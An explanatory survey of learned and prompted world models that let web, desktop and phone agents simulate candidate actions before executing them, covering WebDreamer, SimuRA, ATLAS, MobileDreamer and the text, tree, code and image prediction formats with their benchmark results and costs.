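# Learned world models as lookahead for web and computer-use agents

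## What lookahead means for an agent that uses a browser or a computer

A web agent is a program that carries out tasks in a browser for a person, such as finding a product or changing an account setting. A computer-use agent does the same across a whole desktop or phone. In current systems, a large language model, often one that also accepts images, receives the contents of the screen and outputs the next click or keystroke. Lookahead means choosing an action by comparing the predicted outcomes of several candidates before executing any of them. The predictions come from a world model, which takes the current state of an interface and an action and predicts the next state. The world model may be a prompted general-purpose language model or a smaller model trained on recorded screen changes.

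Many agents are still reactive, meaning they execute the action they propose without first simulating its outcome. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that produce text, gives the example of a web agent that picks a link without predicting how the pages will change over the clicks that follow.

### Observations and actions

A shopper might want black-and-blue sneakers that keep out the rain, have soft soles and cost less than 90 dollars. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used a request much like this one in a simulated shop with 1.18 million products from Amazon. An agent there starts on a search page, types a query, opens one of the results, picks a colour and perhaps reads the description. It then clicks Buy, which ends the task.

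After every action, the agent receives an observation, which may be a screenshot, the page's HTML or an accessibility tree (a structured text list of the elements on the screen, with their roles and labels). *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lets an agent work from any of these. In one of its accessibility trees, a button appears as "[1582] Add to Cart", and the agent presses it by issuing the action `click [1582]`. The numbering lets the agent choose an element from a list instead of specifying pixel coordinates. The agent can also type, scroll, press key combinations, switch tabs, open an address or go back a page.

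Desktop agents have a wider range of actions. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both, and accepts any mouse or keyboard input written as Python code, such as a click at the coordinates (300, 540). The applications include a terminal, so the agent can also run commands, including ones that delete files.

### The task as a decision process

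Researchers usually write such a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In the notation of Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, it has these parts:

- S, the states. A state holds everything that decides how the site will respond: the open page, the cart, the stock, the shop's database.
- A, the actions, such as clicking an element or entering text.
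- O, the observations, with a function Ω that maps each state to what reaches the agent: o = Ω(s).
- T, the transition function, which maps a state and an action to the next state. In WebArena the code of each website fixes T, and Zhou and colleagues treat it as deterministic.
- R, the reward, which measures whether the agent has done the task.

WebShop computes its reward from the share of the buyer's conditions that the purchase meets. The sneaker request has four conditions: waterproof, soft sole, the right colour and the price limit. An agent that buys a waterproof black-and-blue pair for 80 dollars with a hard sole scores 3/4, provided the product is of the right type. Yao and colleagues hide the list of attributes from the agent, so it must infer "waterproof" from the title and the description.

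A world model has to approximate T from the observation because the full state is unavailable, so Gu and colleagues write the simulation function as sim(o, a). This limits fidelity, the closeness of a predicted state to the state that really follows, however much the model is trained. Suppose someone else bought the last pair a minute ago and the item page has not refreshed. The page looks the same as before, but clicking "Buy now" leads to an out-of-stock notice instead of a confirmation. A predictor that works from the page alone cannot be right both before and after the sale, even though the shop's software is deterministic.

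Two more components complete the agent. The proposer, also called the policy, suggests candidate actions. The evaluator scores or ranks them, with or without predictions of their outcomes. One language model can fill all the roles, which makes them easy to confuse. For example, a world model can correctly predict that clicking Buy produces an order confirmation, but the evaluator must judge whether that order is the one the person wanted.

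### Acting at once, searching the real site, or simulating

On the item page from the earlier example, the colour is still set to the default, white. The proposer suggests selecting black and blue, opening the description, or clicking Buy. A reactive agent executes whichever action the proposer ranks highest. This is fast, but a mistake becomes apparent only after the agent has made it, and mistakes accumulate over a long task.

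In tree search with real interactions, the agent tries actions instead of guessing their results. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that keeps a queue of pages to explore, ordered by score. The agent takes the most promising page from the queue, and a language model judges from the screenshots so far whether the task is complete (1), on track (0.5) or failing (0). The score is the average of 20 such judgements. The agent then executes up to five candidate actions from that page, one at a time, and adds the resulting pages to the queue. When a score passes a threshold or the budget of 20 pages runs out, the agent returns to the best page it found and continues from there.

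With GPT-4o, released in 2024, this raised success from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena and from 18.9% to 26.4% on *VisualWebArena* (2024), a related set of tasks that depend on images. Agents have improved a great deal since. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for the best agents on 300 new tasks, so we cannot tell from the older gains what search would add to a current model. Koh and colleagues' results on search depth are more relevant today because they concern the method. On 200 tasks, success was 24.5% without search, 32.0% when the agent looked one action ahead, 35.0% at two and 37.0% at five. More than half of the gain came from the first step, and looking further still helped. However, every page in that search tree was real. In a rollout, which is a sequence of imagined actions and predicted states each built on the one before, the predictions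 may be wrong and the errors can compound.

After trying one candidate action on the real site, the agent must return to the item page before it can try the next. Koh and colleagues point out that the browser's back button may discard the scroll position and any text already entered, so they reset the environment and replay every action that led to the page. To limit this backtracking, their algorithm gives a new page its parent's score until the search reaches it, instead of scoring it immediately. When Gu and colleagues ran the method on VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, it took 11.4 actions and 786 seconds per task, compared with 4.5 actions and 88 seconds for a reactive agent.

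On a live shop, unlike in a sandbox, a search cannot reset the site after trying an action. If it clicks Buy to find out what happens, it places a real order for the white sneakers. Placing an order is irreversible, meaning that the agent cannot undo its effects. Gu and colleagues give creating an account and changing privacy settings as further examples from a single retail site. A customer can sometimes cancel an order or switch a setting back, but a cancellation is a new action with its own consequences, such as an email and a refund that takes days, and it does not restore the earlier state that the search needs to return to.

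Replay can fail on live sites even when every action is harmless. Prices, stock and search rankings change, so the same clicks may produce a different result ten minutes later. In tests on live websites, *Back to Basics* (2026) also found that bot checks rose with the number of requests from one address, and its experiments left two minutes between runs on the same site. A method that loads many more pages would presumably trigger those checks sooner.

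Koh and colleagues recognised the problem of "destructive actions". They suggested using a classifier or hand-written rules to keep the search away from them, or running the search in a world model. Blocking these actions is simpler, but the agent must eventually click Buy to complete the shopping task, and a rule against exploring that click doesn't help it decide when to do so.

With simulation, the world model first predicts the result of each candidate action on the item page: the same page with black and blue selected, a page of product details, or a confirmation for white sneakers. The evaluator scores these predictions, and the agent executes only the action a that maximises score(sim(o, a)). It then observes the real page that results and starts again. The number of steps simulated before each choice is the horizon, H; in this example, H = 1. Simulating a bad candidate takes some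 computation but changes nothing in the shop. However, the prediction may be wrong. If the world model predicts a confirmation for black-and-blue sneakers, the agent may click Buy and end up with the white pair, just as a careless reactive agent would.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea is much older than language models. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world and try out actions on them. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990–91 brought this into reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, by combining real experience, model learning, planning and acting in a single loop. Control engineers had meanwhile developed model predictive control, in which a controller simulates each option over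 a limited horizon, carries out the first action of the best one, measures what happened, and plans again. The simulating agent in the shop follows the same scheme. Replanning after every step stops the whole task from depending on one wrong prediction.

Learned world models later did well in Atari games. Gu and colleagues note that games were comparatively easy because their dynamics are well defined and the set of actions is small and fixed. Every web page, however, offers different things to click, and a model trained from scratch would have to learn what a shopping cart is. Language models have already learned much of this from their training text.

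Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, showed how to draw on it. They prompted one language model in two ways, once to propose actions and once to predict the resulting state. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking coloured blocks, the state is a sentence or two describing which block sits where, and an action is a move such as picking up the orange block. A planning method called Monte Carlo tree search then explores the imagined states. At each state s it follows the action a with the highest value of

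Q(s, a) + w · √(ln N(s) / N(s′))

where Q is the estimated future reward, N(s) counts the visits to the current state, N(s′) counts the visits to the state that the action leads to, and w sets the weight of the second term. That term is large for moves the search has rarely tried, so the search does not settle too early on a favourite. At the edge of the explored tree, the model proposes new moves and predicts their results, plays one line forward to an end, and passes the rewards back up the path. All of this takes place in generated text, with no contact with a real environment.

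The method solved 64% of problems requiring two, four or six moves, while the same model solved almost none when it reasoned step by step without tracking states. But Blocksworld has three advantages that a shop's website lacks: the description of the blocks contains everything that matters, fixed rules determine which moves are valid, and the program can compare a predicted arrangement with the goal condition by condition.

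Late in 2024, two groups nevertheless applied the approach to the web. Gu and colleagues built WebDreamer, which prompts a language model to describe what each action would change. Chae and colleagues trained a world model on a small amount of data from the sites in question. Li and colleagues date the start of the field's rapid growth to 2025.

### The test environments

Some methods can run only in an environment that the experimenter can reset, and the benchmarks differ on this point. WebArena has 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, with scripts that restore a fixed starting state. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks on three such sites. Kerboua and colleagues observe that both benchmarks keep their state between tasks by default, so an order that an agent places in one task can affect a later one. Their own benchmark resets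 every application before each task. WebShop has 12,087 written instructions and covers only shopping.

Online-Mind2Web, presented in *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The tasks are graded by the number of steps a person needs: up to five for easy, six to ten for medium, and eleven or more for hard. A language model judges success and agrees with human judges about 85% of the time. Its success rates differ from the human ones by 3.8% on average, so a reported gain of a few points could partly reflect judging error. The sites also change, and *Back to Basics* had to drop 20 of the tasks because nine websites blocked its agents.

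OSWorld has 369 desktop tasks that run in virtual machines, which an experimenter can restore to a saved snapshot. Tasks in its successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), take more than 250 agent steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original, so looking ahead one or two steps covers very little of a task.

AndroidWorld and AndroidControl are both Android benchmarks, but AndroidWorld is a working system and AndroidControl is a fixed set of recordings. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) has 116 tasks in 20 apps, and specialised agents have since come close to the maximum score on its simpler tasks, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). AndroidControl, introduced in *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop and colleagues, 2024), contains 15,283 demonstrations by people using 833 apps, with a screenshot and an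 accessibility tree for each step. Researchers can use these recordings to check a world model's prediction against the screen that came next, but only for the action the person took. The recordings don't show what any other tap would have done, and lookahead depends on comparing those alternatives.

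## The lookahead loop: proposing, simulating, scoring and acting

In their main experiments with WebDreamer, Gu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to do every part of lookahead, without extra training. They later trained a smaller model, Dreamer-7B, to make the predictions. Several later agents keep WebDreamer's loop and replace one or two of its parts.

### One step of WebDreamer

Gu and colleagues illustrate the loop with an agent looking for a disk in an online shop. It has three candidate actions: click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into a text box.

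The candidates come from a sampling method that Koh and colleagues used for tree search. They prompt the model 20 times on the same page, count how often each action comes up, and keep the most frequent ones. The rest of the loop can only choose among these, so even accurate prediction cannot recover the right action if it never comes up in the samples.

A second prompt removes candidates that are very unlikely to help. The model must give a reason for each action, keep any that might be useful later, even indirectly, and keep at least one. When one action is clearly best, the model may keep only that one, in which case the simulation cannot change the choice. On 100 shopping tasks, success fell when Gu and colleagues removed this filter, which they attribute to noise from irrelevant candidates. This makes sense for a method that picks the highest of several imperfect scores, because each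 extra bad candidate adds a chance that an overrated action will be chosen.

In the next step, simulation, the model receives a screenshot and one candidate action and describes only which page elements would appear, disappear or have new content. For the click on "Electronics", it predicts that three subcategories will appear, including "Computers & Accessories".

With a horizon of 1, the rollout ends there. The disk example has a horizon of 2, so the model also generates the agent's next action on the predicted page, clicking "Computers & Accessories", and predicts the result. It has no new screenshot for this second prediction, so it uses the original one and its own description of the first change. Gu and colleagues kept the horizon at 1 in their main experiments because longer horizons brought diminishing returns.

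The model then judges each rollout on the scale that Koh and colleagues used for real pages: 1.0 for complete, 0.5 for on track and 0 for incorrect. The instructions also warn the model that the predicted changes may be wrong, and that an unreasonable prediction probably means failure. WebDreamer repeats the judgement n times for each rollout τ and averages the results:

V(τ) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n, where each v is 0, 0.5 or 1.0

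In the example, "Electronics" scores 0.8, which could be the average of five judgements of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose typing "Disk" gets one 1.0 and four 0.5s, for an average of 0.6, and "Office Products" gets four 0.5s and a 0, for an average of 0.4. The agent clicks "Electronics", the highest-scoring option. It then discards the simulated second click, observes the page that actually loads, and repeats the process with new candidates. The loop ends when the model issues a stop action, the agent reaches its step limit, or the agent has repeated the same action more than three times.

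### What a step costs

One rollout needs H predictions and H − 1 imagined actions, which makes 2H − 1 model outputs. If the proposer takes p samples, m candidates survive the filter and each rollout gets n judgements, then one real action costs

p + 1 + m(2H − 1) + mn

outputs, where the 1 is the filter. With 20 samples, three candidates, five judgements and a horizon of 1, that is 20 + 1 + 3 + 15 = 39. Only three of the 39 are predictions. Raising the horizon to 2 adds six outputs, while raising the judgements from five to 20 adds 45. At short horizons, then, most of the work goes into sampling and judging rather than simulating.

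With a horizon of 3, WebDreamer makes only nine predictions per step because it follows a single imagined action from each predicted page. If it tried three actions on every predicted page, it would make 3 + 9 + 27 = 39.

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reduces the count further. Its world model writes a whole multi-step rollout in one response. Its proposer offers several actions only when its confidence is low, and otherwise m is 1. A separate check removes duplicate actions before any simulation starts.

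Many of the outputs can run in parallel, but some have to wait for others. The proposals come first, then the filter, then the 2H − 1 parts of a rollout in order, then the judgements. That is at least 2H + 2 rounds, so four at a horizon of 1, where a reactive agent needs one. Gu and colleagues measured the effect on VisualWebArena's three sites, in real actions and seconds per task:

| Site | Reactive agent | WebDreamer | Tree search on the real site |
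|---|---|---|---|
| Classifieds | 3.4 actions, 68 s | 4.1 actions, 184 s | 9.9 actions, 749 s |
| Reddit | 5.1 actions, 84 s | 5.2 actions, 234 s | 13.6 actions, 972 s |
| Shopping | 4.5 actions, 88 s | 4.5 actions, 179 s | 11.4 actions, 786 s |

WebDreamer takes roughly a quarter of the time that tree search does, and hardly more real actions than the reactive agent. Gu and colleagues call the simulation overhead minimal, which is fair compared with tree search, but users would wait two to three times as long as with a reactive agent. They put the cost at about one dollar per task at the GPT-4o prices of the time.

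### Results with GPT-4o, and what has changed since

On VisualWebArena, WebDreamer raised GPT-4o's success rate from 17.6% as a reactive agent to 23.6%, while tree search, an older method that visits the actual pages, reached 26.2%. Simulation thus achieved about 70% of tree search's gain. Gu and colleagues report slightly different figures elsewhere, with 23.2% for WebDreamer in a later table, and 17.7% for the reactive agent and 26.4% for tree search in the first version of the paper. The three methods rank in the same order throughout.

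That first version also splits the tasks by difficulty:

| Difficulty | Reactive agent | WebDreamer | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 28.8% | 37.4% | 42.3% |
| Medium | 16.4% | 24.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 12.7% | 14.9% |

WebDreamer slightly outperformed tree search on medium tasks but added only two points on hard ones. Gu and colleagues attributed the small gain on hard tasks to simulations becoming less accurate as the number of steps grows.

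Gu and colleagues also tested WebDreamer on live websites. Success rose from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, and from 20.2% to 25% on Mind2Web-Live, which has 104 tasks on 69 real websites. The Mind2Web-Live result is weak evidence by itself because the gain is five tasks, or three if the reactive agent's score is 22.1%, as the first version of the paper reported.

These results are now dated, especially the comparison with tree search. *WebOperator* (2025) presents a tree search with safer backtracking that reaches 54.6% on WebArena, compared with 19.2% for the method of Koh and colleagues using the same GPT-4o. With half the search budget, it still reaches 42.7%. Results on WebArena and VisualWebArena can't be compared directly. Still, search in the real environment evidently had far more room to improve than the 2024 comparison suggested, and a simulated search that came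 close to the old version may be far behind the new one.

A newer test of the loop had mixed results. In *How To Train Your World Model*, Ashok, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had a frozen language model propose five actions, predicted one outcome for each, and had the same model score each outcome from 1 to 10. One of their environments was the simulated shop from WebShop. They scaled the rewards so that an agent with perfect predictions, supplied by the real environment, earns 1.0.

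The strongest agent, Gemma-4-31B, scored 0.90 without a world model. Predictions from a prompted world model lowered its score to 0.60, while those from a fine-tuned one raised it to 0.94. The much weaker Llama3-8B scored 0.04 without a world model, 0.07 with prompted predictions and 0.49 with fine-tuned ones.

Even perfect predictions could have raised the strong agent's reward by at most 0.10. Its reward probably fell because a capable proposer's first choice is usually right, so a scorer using faulty predictions has many more chances to reject a good action than to correct a bad one. WebDreamer's gains came from an agent that failed more than four tasks in five, and adding untrained lookahead to a much better agent may make it worse.

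### SimuRA: planning in ordinary language

WebDreamer's candidate actions are browser commands, and its predictions are lists of changes to a particular screenshot. *SimuRA* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2025) instead carries out the whole comparison in ordinary language and uses separate components to connect it to the browser.

An encoder reads the accessibility tree of the visible part of the page and writes a summary. The state consists of this summary and a selective memory of earlier summaries and actions. The policy proposes actions as short phrases, such as clicking on the search button, without element numbers. Since the model often phrases the same action differently, another prompt groups the 20 sampled phrases into distinct actions. The world model then writes a summary of the page that would follow each action, and a critic judges each summary 20 times on much the same scale as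 WebDreamer's. Finally, an actor, which sees the page text again, turns the winning phrase into a command for a specific element.

Deng and colleagues give several reasons for describing pages and actions in language. A summary can leave out advertisements and other clutter. A phrase can express the intention behind a command, since clicking on a flight may mean checking its price or committing to it. One phrase, such as "exploring the website", can also stand for several commands, which shortens a rollout. However, the planner cannot use anything the encoder leaves out, and this version misses images and layout because it reads only text.

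Their rule for choosing an action takes uncertainty into account. With a horizon of one step it comes to

a* = argmaxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

where s is the summarised state, p is the probability that the world model gives to a next state s′, and v is the critic's value for it. The sum runs over all the possible next states. In practice the agent samples one prediction per action. If a purchase button usually leads to a confirmation but sometimes to an out-of-stock notice, the action gets the value of whichever page the model happened to write. The architecture also allows deeper tree search, but the experiments looked only one step ahead.

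To test SimuRA, Deng and colleagues built FlightQA, a set of 90 questions about live flight searches. They started with 15 requests with three constraints each, such as the route and the ticket type, and added one constraint at a time until each had eight. SimuRA answered 32.2% of the questions correctly. The paper's main comparison is with BrowsingAgent, an existing open-source agent that scored 0%. But 93.3% of BrowsingAgent's runs ended in action errors, so the comparison mostly shows that it could not operate the website.

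A more useful baseline keeps SimuRA's encoder, memory and actor but takes the first action the policy suggests. It scored 14.4%, compared with 32.2% with lookahead, a statistically significant difference. Most of the gain came from finishing more often. With lookahead the agent returned 35 answers, 29 of them correct, and without it 15 answers, 13 of them correct. Lookahead did not make the answers more reliable, but it reduced the share of runs that ended in repeated actions from 44.4% to 18.9%.

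On 100 questions from FanOutQA, which require facts from several websites, lookahead raised accuracy from 20.2% to 29.8%. On 100 WebArena tasks, it raised success from 19% to 23%. Both experiments used GPT-4o in November and December 2024. While working on FanOutQA, Deng and colleagues noticed that the lookahead agent performed worse with newer versions of GPT-4o, and they suspect that the model had begun to respond differently to the same prompts. When every stage of the loop relies on prompting, such a change can affect any of them.

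The comparison is also uneven because the baseline takes one sample from the policy, while the lookahead agent draws 20 and scores every distinct action among them. Some of the improvement could come from having more candidates to choose from, regardless of how accurate the predictions are.

### ATLAS: remembering outcomes instead of imagining them

A language model that has never seen a site's admin panel has to guess what its "Reports" button does. *WebATLAS* (Cheng, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a group of lightweight agents explore the site before the main agent attempts any tasks. They are instructed to cover as much of the site as possible and get no reward for completing tasks, so that nothing about the test leaks into the agent's memory.

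The system stores each transition as a triple of the page, the action and the page that followed. A language model adds a short note on what changed and what the agent can now do, for example that clicking "Reports" reveals links for sales and products. Cheng and colleagues call this store a cognitive map. A second memory holds the site's rules and hazards, such as a date field that accepts only the MM/DD/YYYY format.

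When the agent works on a task, a planner divides it into subgoals and an actor proposes several next actions. The agent looks up the outcome of each action in the map, and repeats this for D steps to build a rollout. A critic assigns the rollout a value V, which the agent then reduces for every uncertain transition along the way:

Ṽ(τ) = V(τ) · ∏ (1 − U(s, a))

Here U(s, a) is the uncertainty about what action a does in state s. Take a rollout worth 0.8 with two transitions whose uncertainties are 0.1 and 0.3. Its adjusted value is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.50. A rollout worth 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.05 at each of its two steps has an adjusted value of 0.54, so the agent chooses it instead. The agent therefore tends to favor parts of the site that it knows. If a real page later differs too much from the expected one, the planner revises the plan.

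A recorded page is more trustworthy than an invented one, but the map has recordings only for transitions that an explorer has tried, and it returns a generic placeholder for anything else. A recording can also go out of date, for instance when the cart held two items during exploration and holds five now. The map can show what follows "Place order" only if an explorer has placed an order, which is harmless on a self-hosted copy of a shop but costs money on a live one. Cheng and colleagues are right that their lookahead executes nothing while it compares actions, but some of the risk remains in the earlier exploration.

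On WebArena-Lite, a cleaned-up set of 165 WebArena tasks, the full agent reached 63.0%. AgentOccam, which it extends, reached 47.9% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Plan-and-Act, the best earlier system in the comparison, reached 53.9%, but it relies on models fine-tuned for the websites.

It is hard to say how much of the 15-point gain comes from lookahead, because Cheng and colleagues' table has no row with the map and the planner but without lookahead. Adding the map with raw page contents lowered the base agent's score to 44.8%, while adding the map with summaries raised it to 57.4%. Adding only the planner gave 50.9%, and combining the summarised map, the planner and lookahead gave 63.0%. The conference abstract for *ATLAS*, as the agent is also known, reports sizable drops without the lookahead-based replanner, but the table contains no such drop. The table's figures for the base agent, AgentOccam,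 also differ from those in the main results. On the shop's admin site, AgentOccam scores 54.3% in one table and 42.9% in the other. The best-supported finding is that a summarised map of the site helps a great deal, and an agent can benefit from it without simulating anything.

### Scoring candidates separately or ranking them together

WebDreamer and SimuRA judge each predicted outcome without reference to the others. The three-level scale makes it hard to tell candidates apart this way at short horizons. If the request in the disk example is to buy a disk, the agent has still bought nothing after two clicks through the shop's categories, or after typing "Disk" into the text box. A strict judge should therefore answer "on track" every time for both rollouts, which gives each a score of 0.5. An average of 0.8 can arise only if some of the judgements call an unfinished purchase complete. The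 gap between two candidates' scores then partly measures how easily the model overrates each of them.

Averaging makes the scale finer but does not remove this problem, and small samples add noise. With five judgements, the average moves in steps of 0.1. If each judgement has a 60% chance of being 1.0 and a 40% chance of being 0.5, the average of five has a standard error of about 0.11. A candidate with an expected score of 0.8 will then quite often score below one with an expected score of 0.7. Using twenty judgements halves the error to about 0.055 but takes four times as much compute.

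Gu and colleagues checked how well such scores separate right actions from wrong ones. They took 141 decision points from 44 tasks, paired the correct action at each with incorrect ones (279 in total), and scored the predicted outcomes. With GPT-4o as the world model, the correct action scored at least as high as the incorrect one in 87.1% of pairs. At 80.9% of decision points, no incorrect action scored higher than the correct one. This held at every decision point in only 52.3% of tasks, which is about what one would expect from a roughly 80% chance at each of three or so points. These figures count ties as correct, so an agent that has to pick one action would do somewhat worse.

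Mei and colleagues object to absolute scores on similar grounds, because the scores may not reflect the difference when plausible rollouts differ only subtly. Their agent puts all the rollouts into one prompt and has the model rank them, a method known as listwise ranking. In the disk example, the model would compare a category page with a list of disks for sale. Both are on track, but it could prefer the list because it is closer to a purchase.

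Some evidence suggests that models are good at comparisons of this kind. Mei and colleagues gave three models pairs of short page sequences, one from a successful attempt at a task and one from a failed one. The models picked the more promising sequence 84% to 87% of the time. But these were real pages, and an agent has to rank predicted ones, which may be wrong in ways that make a bad action look good. A finer scale doesn't solve that problem. Ashok and colleagues used ten-point scores, and poor predictions still hurt their best agent's performance.

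Ranking also takes fewer calls, since one output can replace m × n separate judgements, but all the rollouts have to fit into one prompt, and their order may influence the result. A ranking also doesn't provide scores that the agent can use in later steps. Koh and colleagues need scores that are comparable across pages, because their search compares pages found at different times and stops when a score passes a threshold. ATLAS needs a score to multiply by its certainty. Its critic also considers whether the agent could recover from the resulting state and whether the action might destroy something, both of which can be judged even with only one candidate.

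The choice between ranking candidates and scoring them separately matters most when every option is bad. If all three candidates would order the wrong pair of shoes, a ranking still puts one of them first. A judge that scores them separately can give all three a 0, and a minimum score would then stop the agent from ordering any of them. WebDreamer as described has no minimum score, so it would execute one of the three anyway.

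## What the world model predicts: text, page structure, code, images or latent vectors

An evaluator can consider only what a prediction contains. WebDreamer predicts a list of changes to the page, while SimuRA predicts a summary of the whole page. Other world models output an accessibility tree, code that a browser renders as an image, a screenshot, or a latent vector. Each format leaves something out, and the amount of computation needed varies widely between them.

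Suppose a word processor has a Save dialog open, with "budget" as the file name and buttons for Save and Cancel. The document behind the dialog contains a photograph. If the agent presses Save, the dialog normally closes and the title bar changes from "Document1" to "budget". But if the folder already has a file with that name, a second dialog asks whether to replace it.

### Descriptions in words

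The shortest kind of prediction takes the current screen and an action and describes only what changes, such as a dialog closing and the title bar now reading "budget". Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this format delta text in *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*. WebDreamer uses it, as does WMA, the web world model that Chae and colleagues trained. Delta text uses few tokens, but it leaves out everything that stays the same, so the evaluator also needs the current screen. It also rarely gives the positions of screen elements, which an agent would need to simulate a click on the next screen.

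A full description covers the whole next screen, including the toolbar, the text and the photograph. This suits actions that open a new page, where a list of changes would have little to refer back to. But a click on Save changes almost nothing, and the new title may get lost among sentences about the toolbar.

Xu and colleagues trained models to predict changes and full descriptions, and tested them on MobileWorldBench, where a language model rates each prediction from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and relevance. Out of 15, their 8-billion-parameter model scored 12.53 for changes and 8.07 for full descriptions. GPT-5.2, without special training, scored 10.48 and 8.11. Descriptions of changes contain fewer statements that could be wrong, so their higher scores don't show that they are more useful.

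### Accessibility trees and sketches of the layout

A world model can instead take the current accessibility tree and write out the complete tree of the next page. To predict the result of clicking Save, it would delete the lines for the dialog and its buttons, change the title line, and copy everything else. An imagined follow-up action can then refer to an element by its number, as on a real page. But the model must reproduce perhaps hundreds of unchanged lines to convey one change, and it could make a mistake in any of them. The tree also represents the photograph with a text label at most.

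*MobileDreamer* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a lighter version. A text-recognition model turns a phone screenshot into a list of elements, each with a type, its text and the corner coordinates of its box. The new title might appear as `label=text; text="budget"; bbox=[410,12,520,36]`. The world model, an 8-billion-parameter language model, takes the current list and a candidate action and predicts the list for the next screen. The list leaves out most colours, pictures and icons without text, so a greyed-out Save button could look the same as a working one.

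Ordinary language-model training suits such lists badly, because it compares the output with the reference token by token. It penalises a correct list in a different order, or a box that is one pixel off. Cao and colleagues therefore pair each predicted element with a real one and choose the pairing with the lowest total cost. The cost of one pair is

C = λ₁(1 − IoU) + λ₂(−log p) + λ₃(1 − cos)

where IoU is the overlap of the two boxes divided by the total area they cover, p is the probability that the model gives to the correct type, cos measures how similar the texts are in meaning, and the λs are weights. Two boxes of 200 by 200 pixels that differ by one pixel in each direction have an IoU of 0.98, so the shift costs almost nothing.

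On 2,100 held-out transitions, the model reached an F1 score of 0.76, which combines the share of predicted elements that were correct with the share of real elements that the model found. The same language model scored 0.43 before training and 0.74 with ordinary training alone, so the pairing method added only 0.02. The test is also lenient, because an element counts as correct if either its position or its text is close enough. A prediction that left "Document1" in the title bar would still get credit for the title bar, although the title is the only lasting sign that the save worked.

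MobileDreamer uses these lists to look more than one step ahead. The agent proposes M actions, and the world model predicts the screen that follows each one. The agent then proposes M more actions on every predicted screen, and the process repeats to build a tree of depth d. With M = 3 and d = 2, this takes 3 + 9 = 12 predictions. The agent chooses its action after reading a text summary of the whole tree along with the real screenshot.

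With these settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success on AndroidWorld rose from 60.5% to 65.8%, and the average gain over five models was 5.3 points. On the 64 tasks that the agent solved both with and without lookahead, it took 8.7 steps with lookahead and 10.8 without. With one action per screen, success was 63.2% at depth 1, 64.3% at depth 2 and 64.0% at depth 3. At depth 2, success rose to 65.8% with three actions per screen and fell to 65.2% with five. Most of these differences amount to one or two tasks, since each of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks is worth 0.86 points. The result for one action at depth 1 is more informative, because the agent had no alternatives to compare and still gained 2.6 points, half of the total gain. Presumably it reconsidered its proposed action after seeing the likely result.

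### Code that a browser can draw

Two models from early 2026, Code2World and gWorld, take a screenshot and an action and write code for the next screen, which a renderer turns into an image. For Save, the code would describe the toolbar, the text and the new title, with no dialog. The renderer draws the letters from a font, so "budget" is sharp if the model wrote the right word. The code can also preserve positions and shapes, but it cannot reproduce the photograph, so a grey box or an invented picture takes its place. Most of the output is markup that an evaluator never sees, so the model has to generate much more than it would for a text description.

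Xu and colleagues compared such models on Code2World's own benchmark, which averages six scores out of 100. These measure whether the predicted screen fits the action, whether the action can be recognised from the screen, how well the elements match, how well the layout matches, and how similar the images are according to two vision models. Code2World, with 8 billion parameters, scored 75.5, about level with GPT-5's 74.6. Xu and colleagues' own code model scored 85.4. Its largest lead over Code2World was 25 points, on image similarity measured with DINOv2, one of the two vision models. Xu and colleagues had used DINOv2 to remove badly rendered examples from their training data, so this part of the lead is less surprising than the rest.

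### A generated screenshot

The most direct approach is to generate the next screenshot. ViMo (2025) was an early model that did this for phone apps. It generates the graphics with placeholders where text belongs and fills in the text separately, because image generators render small text poorly.

Xu and colleagues' image generator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. It scored 82 and 67 for overall visual similarity but only 32 for matching elements and 34 for layout. A screen generated to show what happens after the agent clicks Save could look convincing but have an unreadable file name. Errors can also build up if the model generates each screenshot from the last one it generated.

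Generating images with diffusion is also slow. Xu and colleagues used 40 denoising steps per image, and in their timings with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, diffusion took roughly 300 times as long as the code format. Yu, Choi and colleagues found a smaller ratio in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026), between 9 and 15 on recorded tasks and between 1.5 and 6.3 on AndroidWorld. Differences in hardware or batching may explain the gap, but diffusion was the slowest format in both studies.

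### The Computer-Using World Model: text first, then an image

Pressing Save in a dialog changes a small part of the screen, so a model that generates every pixel mostly copies what was already there. *Computer-Using World Model* (Guan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) splits the prediction between two models. The first, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, takes the screenshot and the action and describes the change in text. The second, an image-editing diffusion model called Qwen-Image-Edit, takes the same screenshot and the description and edits the picture. For Save, it would remove the dialog and redraw the title. It would also have to fill in whatever the dialog was covering, which the current screenshot does not show and the text description can leave out.

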